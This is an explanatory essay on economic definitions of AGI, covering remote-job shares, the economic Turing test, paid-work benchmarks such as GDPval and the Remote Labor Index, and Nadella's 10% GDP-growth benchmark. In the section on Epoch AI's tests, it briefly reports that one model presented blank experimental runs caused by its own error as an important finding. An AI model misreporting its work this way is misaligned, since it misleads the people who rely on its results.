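A definition limited to remote work leaves out more than half of US jobs and wages. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) classified every occupation by whether it could be done entirely from home, then combined the results with employment counts. They found that 37% of US jobs qualified, accounting for 46% of all wages. The other 63% of jobs, with 54% of wages, include most nursing, cooking, building and driving. The figures imply that the average job that could be done from home paid about 45% more than the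 average job that could not.

These numbers describe what was possible. Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?* notes that only about 5% of Americans actually worked from home before the pandemic, and that Dingel and Neiman regard 37% as an upper bound for jobs that can be done entirely from home. The share of tasks that can be done from home could be higher, because people whose jobs can't be, such as nurses and site managers, also write reports. Dingel and Neiman also examined 85 other countries and found fewer remote-capable jobs in poorer economies, so a remote-worker definition covers even less of the work there.

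Jobs that can be done at home account for 46% of wages, but they could not necessarily produce 46% of output without the other workers. In *How many jobs can be done at home?*, a summary of the research published by CEPR, Dingel and Neiman caution that jobs that can be done at home and jobs that can't probably depend on each other. An architect's drawings are worth little if nobody pours the concrete. How much this dependence would limit growth is a separate question from whether the architect's replacement counts as AGI.

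### The Economic Turing test

In a July 2025 interview, transcribed as *Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, the co-founder of the AI company Anthropic described an "economic Turing test", which he said he had not invented. An employer takes on an agent for a trial of one to three months in a particular job. If the employer decides to hire the agent and it then turns out to be a machine, it has passed the test for that role.

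He extended it to the whole economy with a basket of jobs, like the basket of goods used to measure inflation. If an agent could pass the test for about 50% of jobs, weighted by money, Mann would call it "transformative AI," a term he prefers to AGI. He added that the exact threshold did not matter much. Lenny's Newsletter, which published the interview, summarizes his forecast as 2027 or 2028.

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) objects that companies' definitions don't specify which humans AI has to match. The test settles this, because in a hiring trial AI competes with whoever else the employer could hire for the same money. Aguilera Briones concludes that economic definitions can't settle whether current systems are AGI without evidence that those systems substitute for labor. Such evidence is otherwise scarce, but a blind trial could provide some before AI was widely adopted.

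But three months is short enough that an agent could pass and then fail at the annual accounts or in the first serious dispute with a customer. The secrecy also restricts the test to remote work, since an employer would recognize a robot on a building site. If the basket covers all US jobs and "money" means wages, an agent that passed for every job on Dingel and Neiman's list would reach 46%, just short of Mann's 50% threshold. An agent could therefore meet the threshold only if the basket leaves out physical jobs or if the employer knows that some candidates are machines.

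The table compares the definitions as their authors state them.

| Definition | Unit | Work covered | Standard | Cost | Feasibility or hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment test | Jobs | All | Acceptable | Not stated | Feasibility |
| High-level machine intelligence, in the surveys | Tasks | All | Better than human workers | Lower than people's | Feasibility |
| Full automation of labor | Occupations | All | Better than human workers | Lower than people's | Feasibility |
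| Drop-in remote worker | Jobs | Remote | Able to work like a new employee | Not stated | Feasibility, including easy adoption |
| Forecasting Research Institute's AGI | Tasks within occupations | Non-physical | Better than a 90th-percentile professional | Up to five times people's | Feasibility, in a product on sale |
| Economic Turing test | Jobs, weighted by money | Any in principle, remote in practice | Good enough to hire | Whatever the employer accepts | A hiring decision in a trial |

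### Hard cases

The share of a job done by an AI system doesn't determine how much labor it saves, because people may have to check its work. Suppose a system does 95% of an insurance clerk's 40-hour-a-week job, and a human supervisor does the remaining two hours. If the supervisor also needs six hours a week to check the system's work, each job takes eight hours of human time, and one person can do what used to take five. If checking takes 30 hours, each job still takes 32 hours of human time, and the employer saves only a fifth of the labor.

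Neither version counts as full automation, because the survey wording requires "unaided" machines. An occupation could therefore lose four fifths of its workers without becoming "fully automatable." Under the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, doing 95% of the tasks well enough is sufficient for this occupation, so even the version with 30 hours of checking could qualify. The drop-in standard separates the two versions better, because managers also look over new employees' work, but few employers would keep someone whose work took 30 hours a week to check.

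The definitions divide differently on cost. A system that does a $40-an-hour job well but costs $120 an hour fails both survey definitions, passes the Forecasting Research Institute's cost limit and can still meet Nilsson's standard. If its price fell to $39 an hour, it would meet the surveys' cost condition without becoming more capable. The dates survey respondents give are therefore partly forecasts of the price of computing. The result of Mann's test depends on the employer, who might pay triple for work that is urgent or that nobody else is available to do.

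Legal barriers divide the definitions more sharply. A system might design bridges as well as any engineer in a country where only a licensed human may approve the plans. Hernández-Orallo, writing for the OECD, distinguishes what AI will be able to do from what people will allow it to do, and most of the definitions concern only what it will be able to do. Survey respondents were told to ignore jury service, which is also closed to machines by law, so the lack of a license should not matter under the survey's definition either. Aschenbrenner likewise treats regulation as a matter of rollout. An employer in Mann's test, however, would ask for the license, so the system would fail for that role. A change in the law could then let it pass without any change in the system itself.

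These definitions are hardest to apply when a job changes so much that nobody can say whether a machine replaced the worker. Mann said that AI from Intercom, a customer service company that works with Anthropic, resolved 82% of requests without a human. The staff then spent their time on harder requests, including some that companies used to drop for lack of time. Most of the old job is gone, but the employees may still be employed under the same title. Hernández-Orallo calls this displacement rather than replacement, and expects people to take on new tasks such as setting goals for AI systems and monitoring them.

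If those new tasks count as occupations, full automation of labor requires machines that can do them too, and the target moves each time people find new work. To limit this, some definitions compare machines with human workers in a fixed year. A 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) required machines to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The Forecasting Research Institute uses the performance of professionals in 2025. A fixed year keeps the human standard from changing, but it does not by itself settle whether tasks invented later count.

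Redesigning work around AI causes the most trouble for the drop-in remote worker definition. Aschenbrenner assumed that companies would not finish reorganizing around weaker models before the drop-in worker arrived. If they do, the job it was meant to fill may no longer exist, and a company could automate nearly all its office work without ever putting an AI in a human's job. The Automated Coder test is less affected by redesign because it compares losing the AI with losing the staff, whatever the staff now do. But a company rarely has to choose between the two, so outsiders would have to guess which it would choose or take the company's word for it.

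## Testing AI directly on paid work

Employers rarely announce whether an AI system could replace their staff, and economic statistics would show it only after many employers had made the replacement. Some researchers therefore test AI systems on work that people are normally paid to do, and compare the results with what professionals produced. Results vary widely between tests. In 2026 the best AI systems matched or beat experts in 74% of comparisons in an OpenAI test and completed 15.8% of a set of freelance projects. They met an employee's standard on none of the tasks that the research group Epoch AI took from its own office.

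### GDPval: tasks from 44 occupations

In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) argue that adoption and GDP figures can trail a technology by decades, so testing what AI can do gives earlier evidence. To build OpenAI's test, they started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, then chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each sector. An occupation counted as mainly digital if a language model classified at least 60% of its tasks as digital, weighted by factors such as importance and frequency. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year.

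Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a written request, usually with reference files, and an expert's finished product. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer has to prepare a price quote that meets international health standards. The headline average is seven hours of expert work per task, although a more detailed table gives 8.6 hours. The median is four hours, but a few tasks that take weeks raise the average.

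For 220 of the tasks, experts from the same occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabeled results. They ranked the results without knowing which came from a person. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders judged each attempt. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognizable habits and xAI's model Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Graders agreed only 71% of the time, so the rankings partly reflect individual taste.

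Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the first round, with graders rating its work as good as the expert's or better in 47.6% of cases. It was strongest on layout and appearance, while OpenAI's GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reports that the top score had reached 74% by February 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of its comparisons and tied 14%. Two equally good professionals who tied that often would each score 57%, so the model was clearly ahead of the experts on these tasks. The launch materials for GPT-6 Astra left out GDPval, so the 74% comes from a model that was several releases old by late 2026. Newer models would probably score higher.

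### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI tested AI on whole projects in *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025). They bought samples of past work from freelancers, mostly on the platform Upwork, and collected more examples elsewhere. The final set has 240 projects in fields such as architecture, video, game development and data analysis, each with a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. Projects took a person 29 hours and cost $633 on average, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200.

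Three evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which most evaluators find the AI's work acceptable and at least as good as the human's. Evaluators agreed more than 94% of the time in the first round, but high agreement is to be expected when they reject nearly all of the AI's work.

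Manus, the best of the six AI agents in that round, automated 2.5% of the 240 projects, or about six. GPT-5 automated 1.7%. The projects Manus completed were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so its share by price was 1.2%. Evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the AI deliverables, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%, and some deliverables had more than one of these problems. Some videos were eight seconds long when the client had wanted eight minutes, and some houses changed appearance from one view to the next. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, logos and advertisements, written reports and interactive charts.

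Rates rose quickly in 2026. In July, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, or about one project in six. The last figure was later revised down slightly, and Clark (2026) gives it as 16.1% in *Import AI 464*.

Part of the rise since 2025 comes from better testing conditions. Brand and Burnham note that the first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software. The agents tested in July had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a separate AI critic that reviewed drafts and sent them back for correction. The models also improved. Fable 5 scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same round, although it had a budget of $150 per project instead of $50 because of its higher prices. All of these models are older than the ones Epoch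 AI tested in November.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes how Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three of his tasks in February: rebuilding an interactive website for an economic model, writing a newsletter article and copying a finished article to two publishing systems. The agents failed at all three. In the copying task, which was tedious and took Ho about two hours, one agent transferred the main text but made up the footnotes.

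In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A model's score on a task was the share of Epoch's requirements that its work met, and these were the same requirements Epoch would apply to an employee (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%.

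Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, describes a November round with newer models. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models met the standard Epoch expects of a contractor at analyzing a data center. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results, so the benchmarks did not show their 17-point gap on office work.

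The models failed mainly through poor judgment. In October, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and allowed them too little text to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented the blanks as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 studied many examples of Epoch's graphic style but produced a chart too crowded to read easily. In November, models doing research tasks reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking them to check their own work would not have solved the problem.

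The zero pass rate is partly a result of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. A test that drops the tasks AI has mastered can show no passes however much AI improves. The 11 tasks also come from a single research organization, so the result cannot be assumed to hold for office work in general.

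### Why the results diverge

Brand and Burnham also review APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor based on investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The test helps separate some of the possible explanations.

| Test | Average human time | What the AI receives | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 7 hours | Full instructions and only the relevant files | An expert rates the work at least as good as a professional's | 74%, February 2026 |
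| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | Full instructions among many irrelevant files | An AI judge finds the required facts | 30%, February 2026 |
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | A client's brief and the necessary files | A reasonable client would accept the work, and it is at least as good as the freelancer's | 15.8%, July 2026 |
| Epoch AI's test | Varies | A task for which the AI must gather context and use tools | The work meets every requirement for an employee | No task, November 2026 |

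Task length only partly explains how well models score. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks in the table, yet its top score in February was far below GDPval's, partly because Mercor had revised the tasks to make them hard for AI. On GDPval, models did worse on longer tasks, but the Center for AI Safety found that success on the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects took people longer. Models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finished in minutes some coding and digital art that would have taken a person hours.

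The kind of work tested matters more. GDPval consists mostly of research and writing, which current models do well. The Remote Labor Index consists mostly of visual and audio work, because evaluators had to judge it in a web browser, and models are weaker at such work. A model can therefore score low on 3D modeling and animation but high on reports, and neither score represents all remote work.

Missing context is another reason. GDPval requests include everything the model needs, while an employee often has to find out what the manager wants and where the data are. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting the requests to 42% of their original length on average. GPT-5 did worse and had particular trouble working out what had been left out. A newer test simulates nine-hour workdays in which duties change and the AI has to follow an organization's rules. According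 to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026), Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of these days, while 13 of the 18 models completed fewer than 20%. The best model can evidently handle a good deal of workplace context, at least in a simulation.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also define success differently. GDPval compares the AI's work with an expert's, so the AI can win with unusable work if the expert's is worse, or lose with work that is good enough to use. When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they most often judged its work acceptable but weaker than the human's. They rated about 29% of the losing results bad or catastrophic. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI has to match work that a professional has already finished, so the human score is 100% by construction, though a second freelancer given the same brief would probably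 fall short sometimes too.

Epoch's test produced a high average score but no passes because each task has many requirements. Suppose a research report has to meet ten requirements, and a model's reports always meet eight. The model's average score is 80%, but its pass rate is zero. An employee can repair the report in minutes if the two failures are a wrong date and a missing label, but may have to start again if they are a misguided experiment and a false conclusion.

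### How small error rates add up

A project can also fail much more often than any of its steps. Suppose an AI agent prepares a company's monthly accounts in ten steps, such as collecting invoices and matching them to payments. Each step succeeds 90% of the time, and an error in any step spoils the accounts. The chance that all ten steps succeed is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

Testing each step separately would show a 90% success rate, but the company would get correct accounts only about one month in three. For the accounts to be correct 90% of the time, each step would have to succeed about 99% of the time.

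The calculation assumes that an error in one step doesn't change the likelihood of errors in the others, but real errors often have a common cause. If the only problem is that the scanned invoices are illegible one month in ten, which makes every step fail, the accounts are correct 90% of the time. The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects mistakes along the way. An agent that caught and repaired half of its errors would get each step right 95% of the time and the whole task right about 60% of the time.

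Even on simple questions, the strongest models are less consistent than their usual scores suggest. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) uses problems such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related questions. Long projects need this kind of consistency, but the flat results on the Remote Labor Index suggest that how long a project takes a person is a poor guide to how many chances an AI has to fail.

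### The cost of checking

An employer who cannot rely on the AI's work has to pay someone to check it. On the GDPval tasks, an expert needed 404 minutes on average to do the work and 109 minutes to review an AI's version. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, which made it 90 times as fast as the expert. But it won only 39% of the comparisons that Patwardhan and colleagues used for this estimate. If the expert checks every result and does the task from scratch whenever the AI's version is worse, the expected time in minutes is

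4.5 + 109 + (0.61 × 404) ≈ 360

The work then goes only 1.12 times as fast as without AI. GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5% of the time, would have slowed the expert down. Even a model that won every comparison would make the work only about 3.6 times as fast if an expert still spent 109 minutes checking each result.

This estimate is too pessimistic where a weak result needs only small repairs or where experts learn to check faster. It is too optimistic where mistakes are very expensive, because it omits the cost of undetected errors. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing results as catastrophic, for example because they contained a wrong diagnosis. The estimate is also only a calculation, whereas productivity studies observe people using AI at work.

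Using an AI judge would remove most of the cost, but this did not work well for the Remote Labor Index. The Center for AI Safety calibrated a judge on older models and applied it to newer ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators accepted 6.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model of the room was crude and misshapen. A judge had to open the 3D file to notice this, and operating professional software is among current AI agents' weakest skills.

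### What a pass would establish

GDPval matches the Charter definition most closely, because OpenAI chose its occupations by their economic weight. If "work" means only digital tasks, and a system given complete instructions can still count as "highly autonomous," then GPT-5.2 Pro's 60% win rate was already evidence in February 2026 that it outperformed humans at most of that work. If physical work counts, even a perfect score would not show that a system meets the definition, because jobs that people can do from home account for less than half of US wages and GDPval covers only some of them.

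*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) calls it a mistake to choose tasks by economic weight, because AI's impact is very uneven and many tasks do not justify the price of a model like Fable 5.2. It instead tests fields such as chip design and cybersecurity. This is a good way to track the strongest models, but it cannot show whether AI outperforms people at *most* economically valuable work. That requires tasks that represent the whole economy, including cheap and ordinary work.

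The survey definitions require machines to beat people at every task or in every occupation. Testing a sample of tasks cannot prove that machines meet this standard, but a single task that every available machine fails is enough to show that they do not meet it yet. The failure has to hold up under good testing conditions, however, and the Remote Labor Index shows how much those conditions can change. Even perfect scores on these tests would not show whether machines pass Nilsson's employment test, because it counts whole jobs and none of these tests include one.

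A GDPval score is more informative about the Forecasting Research Institute's definition. But AI has to meet that standard in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a model could have a high average score while doing badly in some of them. Win rates in the first round varied widely between occupations. The definition also compares AI with a top professional in each field, and GDPval's experts, though experienced, may not all be that good.

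Epoch's test is the most relevant to the drop-in remote worker, since it applies an employer's own standard to the employer's own tasks. A model that passed all 11 could take over those tasks at Epoch, but not necessarily a whole job, because a job is more than a fixed list of tasks. Ho gives the example of Epoch's podcast, for which the staff prepare questions in advance. If AI wrote better questions, the hard part would become following up on the guest's answers during the recording, and the staff would concentrate on that. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI for intellectual tasks on a computer, but points out that in most jobs using a computer is only one task among many. Brand and Burnham likewise expect that AI with near-perfect scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index would change office jobs without eliminating them, with people spending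 less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it.

The Remote Labor Index has more in common with the economic Turing test, because both depend on whether a customer or employer would be satisfied. But its evaluators take at most 20 minutes to decide and don't spend their own money, while the employer in Mann's test watches a candidate for one to three months. Mazeika and colleagues also left out projects that involve teamwork or contact with the client, which make up much of what an employer would observe. An AI that completed all 240 projects would be a strong candidate for freelance design work but could still fail the employer's trial as an office manager.

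Nadella's benchmark of 10% growth concerns effect, so no score on any of these tests could meet it.

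## The argument from GDP growth

Nadella proposed economic growth as a benchmark because he distrusted the tests that AI companies use to measure their models. In March 2025 he complained that the tests were "saturated," meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the results to be informative. His proposal leads to the argument that AGI has not arrived, because AGI would make the economy grow much faster and that has not happened.

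### Nadella's statements

In February 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Nadella what Microsoft would do with AI that brought in $130 billion a year, ten times its AI revenue at the time. Nadella answered, in the transcript Patel published as *Satya Nadella*, that the first thing to look for was GDP growth. People compared AI to the Industrial Revolution, so he wanted to see similar growth. He called it "nonsensical benchmark hacking" for AI companies to announce that they had reached AGI, and added, "The real benchmark is: the world growing at 10%." In the same answer he also mentioned 7%, and 5% after inflation for the developed world.

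He was more definite on March 18, at the annual meeting of the venture capital firm Madrona. His "formula for when can we say AGI has arrived" was the developed world growing at 10%, according to Madrona's *Inside Microsoft's AI Bet* (2025). For comparison, GeekWire (2025) noted that US GDP grew by 2.8% in 2024.

At Madrona, Nadella offered a test for whether AGI had arrived, but with Patel he used growth to measure whether AI had succeeded and showed little interest in which systems deserved to be called AGI. When Patel asked whether AI would ever automate all cognitive labor, Nadella objected that cognitive labor "is not a static thing." If AI sorts his email, reviewing the drafts it selects becomes a new task, and if AI takes over the reviewing, another task will follow. This is the moving-basket problem that also affects the Charter definition. If Nadella is right that new tasks will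 always appear, no system can ever finish automating cognitive labor, so a test for AGI in that sense would have nothing to detect.

His later statements support both readings. In October 2025 he dismissed AGI as a "nonsensical" term that people had redefined too often, according to TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025). Rather than care about AGI, he preferred to judge software by whether programmers could trust AI-written code as much as they trust a compiler, the program that translates code into machine instructions.

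Nadella returned to the test in June 2026, at a live recording of the technology podcast Hard Fork. He warned that impressive models in an economy growing at 2% were "not going to end well," as transcribed in StationLM's *‘Hard Fork’ Live, Part 1* (2026). That remark is about whether the public benefits from AI, and it doesn't depend on whether AGI exists. One of the hosts later reminded him of his 10% statement. He kept 10% growth as his benchmark for AGI, according to the summary in *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy* (2026), and said the economy would reach it only if companies used AI where the benefit justified the cost.

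In November 2026 Nadella called himself "AGI-pilled," slang for someone who takes the prospect of AGI very seriously. He was talking about how the economy and politics would be organized around AGI, according to a report from The Verge quoted in Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026). He feared an economy with "only capital" and no labor, and doubted that anyone could win a democratic election in it. The remark fits neither reading well, because it includes no growth figure that could serve as a test, and his worry about the politics of AGI clearly shows that he cares about it.

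Only the test supports the conclusion that AGI has not arrived. Someone who refuses to care about AGI until growth picks up could still accept Brockman's opinion that Astra qualifies.

The 10% growth test could be a definition of AGI or a way to detect it. If "AGI" just means AI that produces 10% growth, then AGI has not arrived, but this follows from the definition and doesn't show whether AI can do most human work. If "AGI" means AI that can do most human work, then 10% growth is a sign of it, and anyone who relies on that sign needs reasons to expect AGI to cause such growth.

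### Transformative AI and economic doubling times

AI forecasters used growth as a yardstick years before Nadella did. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) gives the definition of "transformative AI" by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, as AI that brings about a transition at least as significant as the agricultural or industrial revolution, in a much shorter time. This definition doesn't require any particular ability, but it also doesn't set a numerical threshold.

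His colleague Ajeya Cotra supplied one in a 2020 draft report. She estimated that world output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. By analogy, she defined transformative AI as software that would cause another tenfold acceleration, from 2–3% a year to 20–30%, if people used it everywhere it was profitable. She put the chance of such AI at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, according to Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*.

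The assumption about use makes Cotra's definition very different from Nadella's benchmark. Suppose an AI system can do all office and laboratory work well and cheaply, and the world economy would grow by 25% a year if people used the system wherever it was profitable. If firms adopt it and growth rises to 25%, it is transformative by Cotra's definition and meets Nadella's benchmark. If governments ban it and growth stays at 3%, the same system fails Nadella's benchmark but is still transformative by Cotra's definition, because it *would* cause the growth if people used it.

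Cotra's proviso thus removes adoption from the test. She defines transformative AI by the growth it could cause, whereas Nadella's benchmark also requires people to use the AI and the economy to respond. To refute a claim that transformative AI exists, a critic would have to show that growth would stay slow even if people used the AI wherever it was profitable, not just that growth is slow. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) omits the proviso when summarizing her definition, which makes the definition seem to require that the growth actually happen.

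The disadvantage of Cotra's definition is that nobody can check it against published statistics. Applying it requires an estimate of what full use would do, and *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cautions that such estimates extend economic models beyond the conditions in which anyone has seen them work. That paper defines "explosive growth" as a year in which world output, as measured by statistical agencies, exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year.

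In a 2018 essay, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used growth to describe how suddenly powerful AI would arrive, rather than to define AI. He predicted a "slow takeoff", which he defined as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. He also expected an eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling.

| | Growth per year | Doubling time | Does the growth have to happen? |
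|---|---|---|---|
| Nadella's benchmark | 10% | 7.3 years | Yes |
| Cotra's transformative AI | 20–30% | 2.6–3.8 years | No, it only has to follow if people use the AI wherever it is profitable |
| Explosive growth | More than 30% | Less than 2.6 years | Yes |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | 19%, later 100% | 4 years, later 1 year | Yes, in that order |

An eight-year doubling requires growth of about 9% a year. The growth Nadella treats as a sign that AGI has arrived would therefore come early in Christiano's sequence, before much faster growth.

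Christiano's distinction also affects how much we can infer from slow growth. In a slow takeoff, weaker AI systems speed up the economy before the most powerful ones exist, so ordinary growth is a reason to think that the most powerful systems are not close. In a fast takeoff, a very powerful system could appear while the economy was still growing at 2% or 3%, so we couldn't use growth statistics to predict it.

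### The argument in four premises

With 10% growth as a sign of AGI, the argument has four premises:

1. If AGI arrived, people would adopt it widely and soon.
2. Wide use of AGI would raise economic growth to about 10% a year.
3. GDP statistics would record the rise.
4. GDP statistics have recorded no such rise.

Therefore, AGI has not arrived.

The argument is valid, meaning that its conclusion must be true if its premises are. If AGI had arrived, it would be in wide use (premise 1), so the economy would be growing at about 10% (premise 2), and the statistics would show that growth (premise 3). The fourth premise contradicts this, so it follows from the premises that AGI has not arrived.

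Anyone who accepts the fourth premise and still believes that Astra is AGI has to reject at least one of the other three. Each could fail for a different reason. Firms might hesitate to adopt AGI. Wide use might add little to total output because something AI cannot supply is scarce. Or AI might provide benefits that GDP doesn't count, just as GDP doesn't count unpaid work at home.

The plausibility of the premises depends on the definition of AGI. If AGI means a drop-in remote worker, the first premise is easier to believe, because employers would not have to redesign their work. The second is harder to believe, because the jobs such a worker could take over account for less than half of US wages. Both premises are more plausible for the machines described in the surveys of AI researchers, which do every task better and more cheaply than people. Every employer would have a reason to adopt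 them, and few kinds of work would be left to slow the economy down. Slow growth is therefore stronger evidence that such machines do not exist than that no system meets OpenAI's Charter definition.

The argument also depends on the word "soon" in its first premise. If AGI takes years to affect growth, today's statistics can show only that it had not arrived that many years ago. OpenAI launched Astra on September 3, 2026, so third-quarter statistics cover only four weeks of its use. Nadella himself expects a long delay. In Patel's second *Satya Nadella* interview, in late 2025, he hoped that AI would transform the economy within 20 or 25 years. If the delay is 20 years, ordinary growth in 2026 would rule out only an AGI built before 2006.

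The premises do not have to be certain for slow growth to count as evidence. Suppose that somebody who has not yet seen the statistics considers it equally likely that AGI has and has not arrived. They give the first premise an 80% chance of being true, the second an 80% chance if the first is true, and the third an 80% chance if the first two are true. If AGI has arrived, the probability of a recorded surge in growth is then

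0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

That leaves a 49% chance of seeing ordinary growth even though AGI exists. If AGI has not arrived, ordinary growth is almost certain. After seeing ordinary growth, the person should lower their probability that AGI has arrived from 50% to

0.49 / (0.49 + 1) ≈ 33%

For someone 95% confident in each premise, the probability would fall from 50% to about 12%. For someone only 50% confident in each, it would fall to 47%. The same growth figures can therefore be strong evidence to one person and weak evidence to another, even if both reason correctly.

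### Growth without AGI

Taken literally, Nadella's formula at Madrona reverses this argument by treating 10% growth in the developed world as enough to say that AGI has arrived. The four premises do not support that step, because they imply that AGI would bring fast growth but not that only AGI could.

Economies have grown faster than 10% for many other reasons. US output rose by almost a fifth in 1942, as the country mobilized for war. Ireland reported growth of about 25% in 2015, mainly because multinational companies moved valuable assets there on paper. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 because it had started to export oil.

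Economies can also grow quickly when they recover from a recession. The advanced economies together grew by more than 5% in 2021, after shrinking in the first year of the pandemic. This was above the lowest figure that Nadella gave Patel, and it happened before the release of ChatGPT. The definition in *Explosive growth from AI automation* avoids this problem by comparing output with its previous peak, so regaining lost output does not count as growth.

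Patel gave a reason to think that worldwide growth of 10% would nevertheless be good evidence of AGI. In a world economy of about $100 trillion, it would mean an extra $10 trillion of output each year. Wages worldwide total about $60 trillion, so he argued that such growth would require AI that automates or supplements a great deal of human labor. Wars, oil discoveries and accounting changes do not raise world growth to 10% for years at a time.

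But AI could cause such a boom without being AGI. Thousands of specialized systems might each transform one industry. Together they could meet the Charter definition, but none of them would be a drop-in remote worker. Sustained world growth of 10% would therefore be strong evidence that machines were doing much of the world's work, but weaker evidence that any single machine had general ability.

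### Checking the 10% figure

Nadella told the Madrona audience that 10% "may have been the peak" of growth in the Industrial Revolution. Britain, where it began, never came close to sustaining that rate. The economic historians Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated in 1992 that British output grew 1% to 1.5% a year in the 1780s and 1790s, and about 2% a year from 1801 to 1831. Output per person rose much more slowly because the population was growing quickly.

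Some industries grew very fast. British cotton production rose by more than 10% a year in the 1780s, but cotton was then too small a part of the economy to raise total output by much.

The developed world already has "Industrial Revolution type of growth," as Nadella put it to Patel, if the phrase means growing as fast as Britain did then. The Industrial Revolution stood out because growth accelerated, from close to zero for centuries to a rate that would double the economy within a lifetime. Cotra's definition uses this acceleration as its comparison and requires ten times today's growth, or 20–30%. Nadella's 10% is far above the growth rates of the Industrial Revolution, but it is about five times the 2% he gave for the developed world, well below a repeat of the acceleration.

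Some countries have sustained growth of about 10% a year. Japan did in the 1960s, and China came close, on official figures, for three decades after its reforms began in 1978. Both started far poorer than the richest countries. They could adopt machinery and methods that already existed elsewhere, invest a large share of their income and move workers from farms to factories. Their growth slowed as they caught up.

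Their experience shows that a large economy can physically grow 10% a year, but not that rich countries can do so, since they have no more advanced economies to copy. Nadella's benchmark makes most sense if AGI would supply new technology and labor fast enough for rich countries to grow as quickly as countries that are catching up.

Nadella also misstated the baseline growth rate. He told Patel that the developed world was growing at 2% "and if you adjust for inflation it's zero." But the usual figure of about 2% is already adjusted for inflation, so he subtracted inflation twice. In 2024, for example, US GDP grew by about 5% at current prices and by 2.8% after inflation.

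The mistake does not affect the four premises, but it makes the existing economy look stagnant and the missing growth look larger than it is.

Nadella's figures also refer to different economies. He gave Patel a standard of 10% growth for the world, and Madrona 10% for the developed world, which produces roughly 60% of world output at market exchange rates. If the developed world grew at 10% and the rest at 4%, the world would grow at about 7.6%. AGI would then have arrived by the standard he gave Madrona in March but not by the one he gave Patel in February.

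At Madrona, Nadella argued that investment in AI infrastructure cannot pay off without faster growth across the economy. He reasoned that if companies spend $100 billion on it, they need to earn roughly $100 billion a year from it, and their customers will pay that only if they gain several times as much.

The reasoning is sensible, but it supports a much lower benchmark. If customers gained five times what they paid, the benefit would be $500 billion a year, or 0.5% of a $100 trillion world economy. In Patel's second interview, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, put the largest cloud companies' spending at $500 billion for the following year. The same calculation then gives a benefit of $2.5 trillion a year, or 2.5% of world output. World growth of 10% would add $10 trillion in the first year and more each year after that. AI could therefore repay very large investments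 without bringing growth close to 10%.

### The case for the benchmark and Microsoft's interest in it

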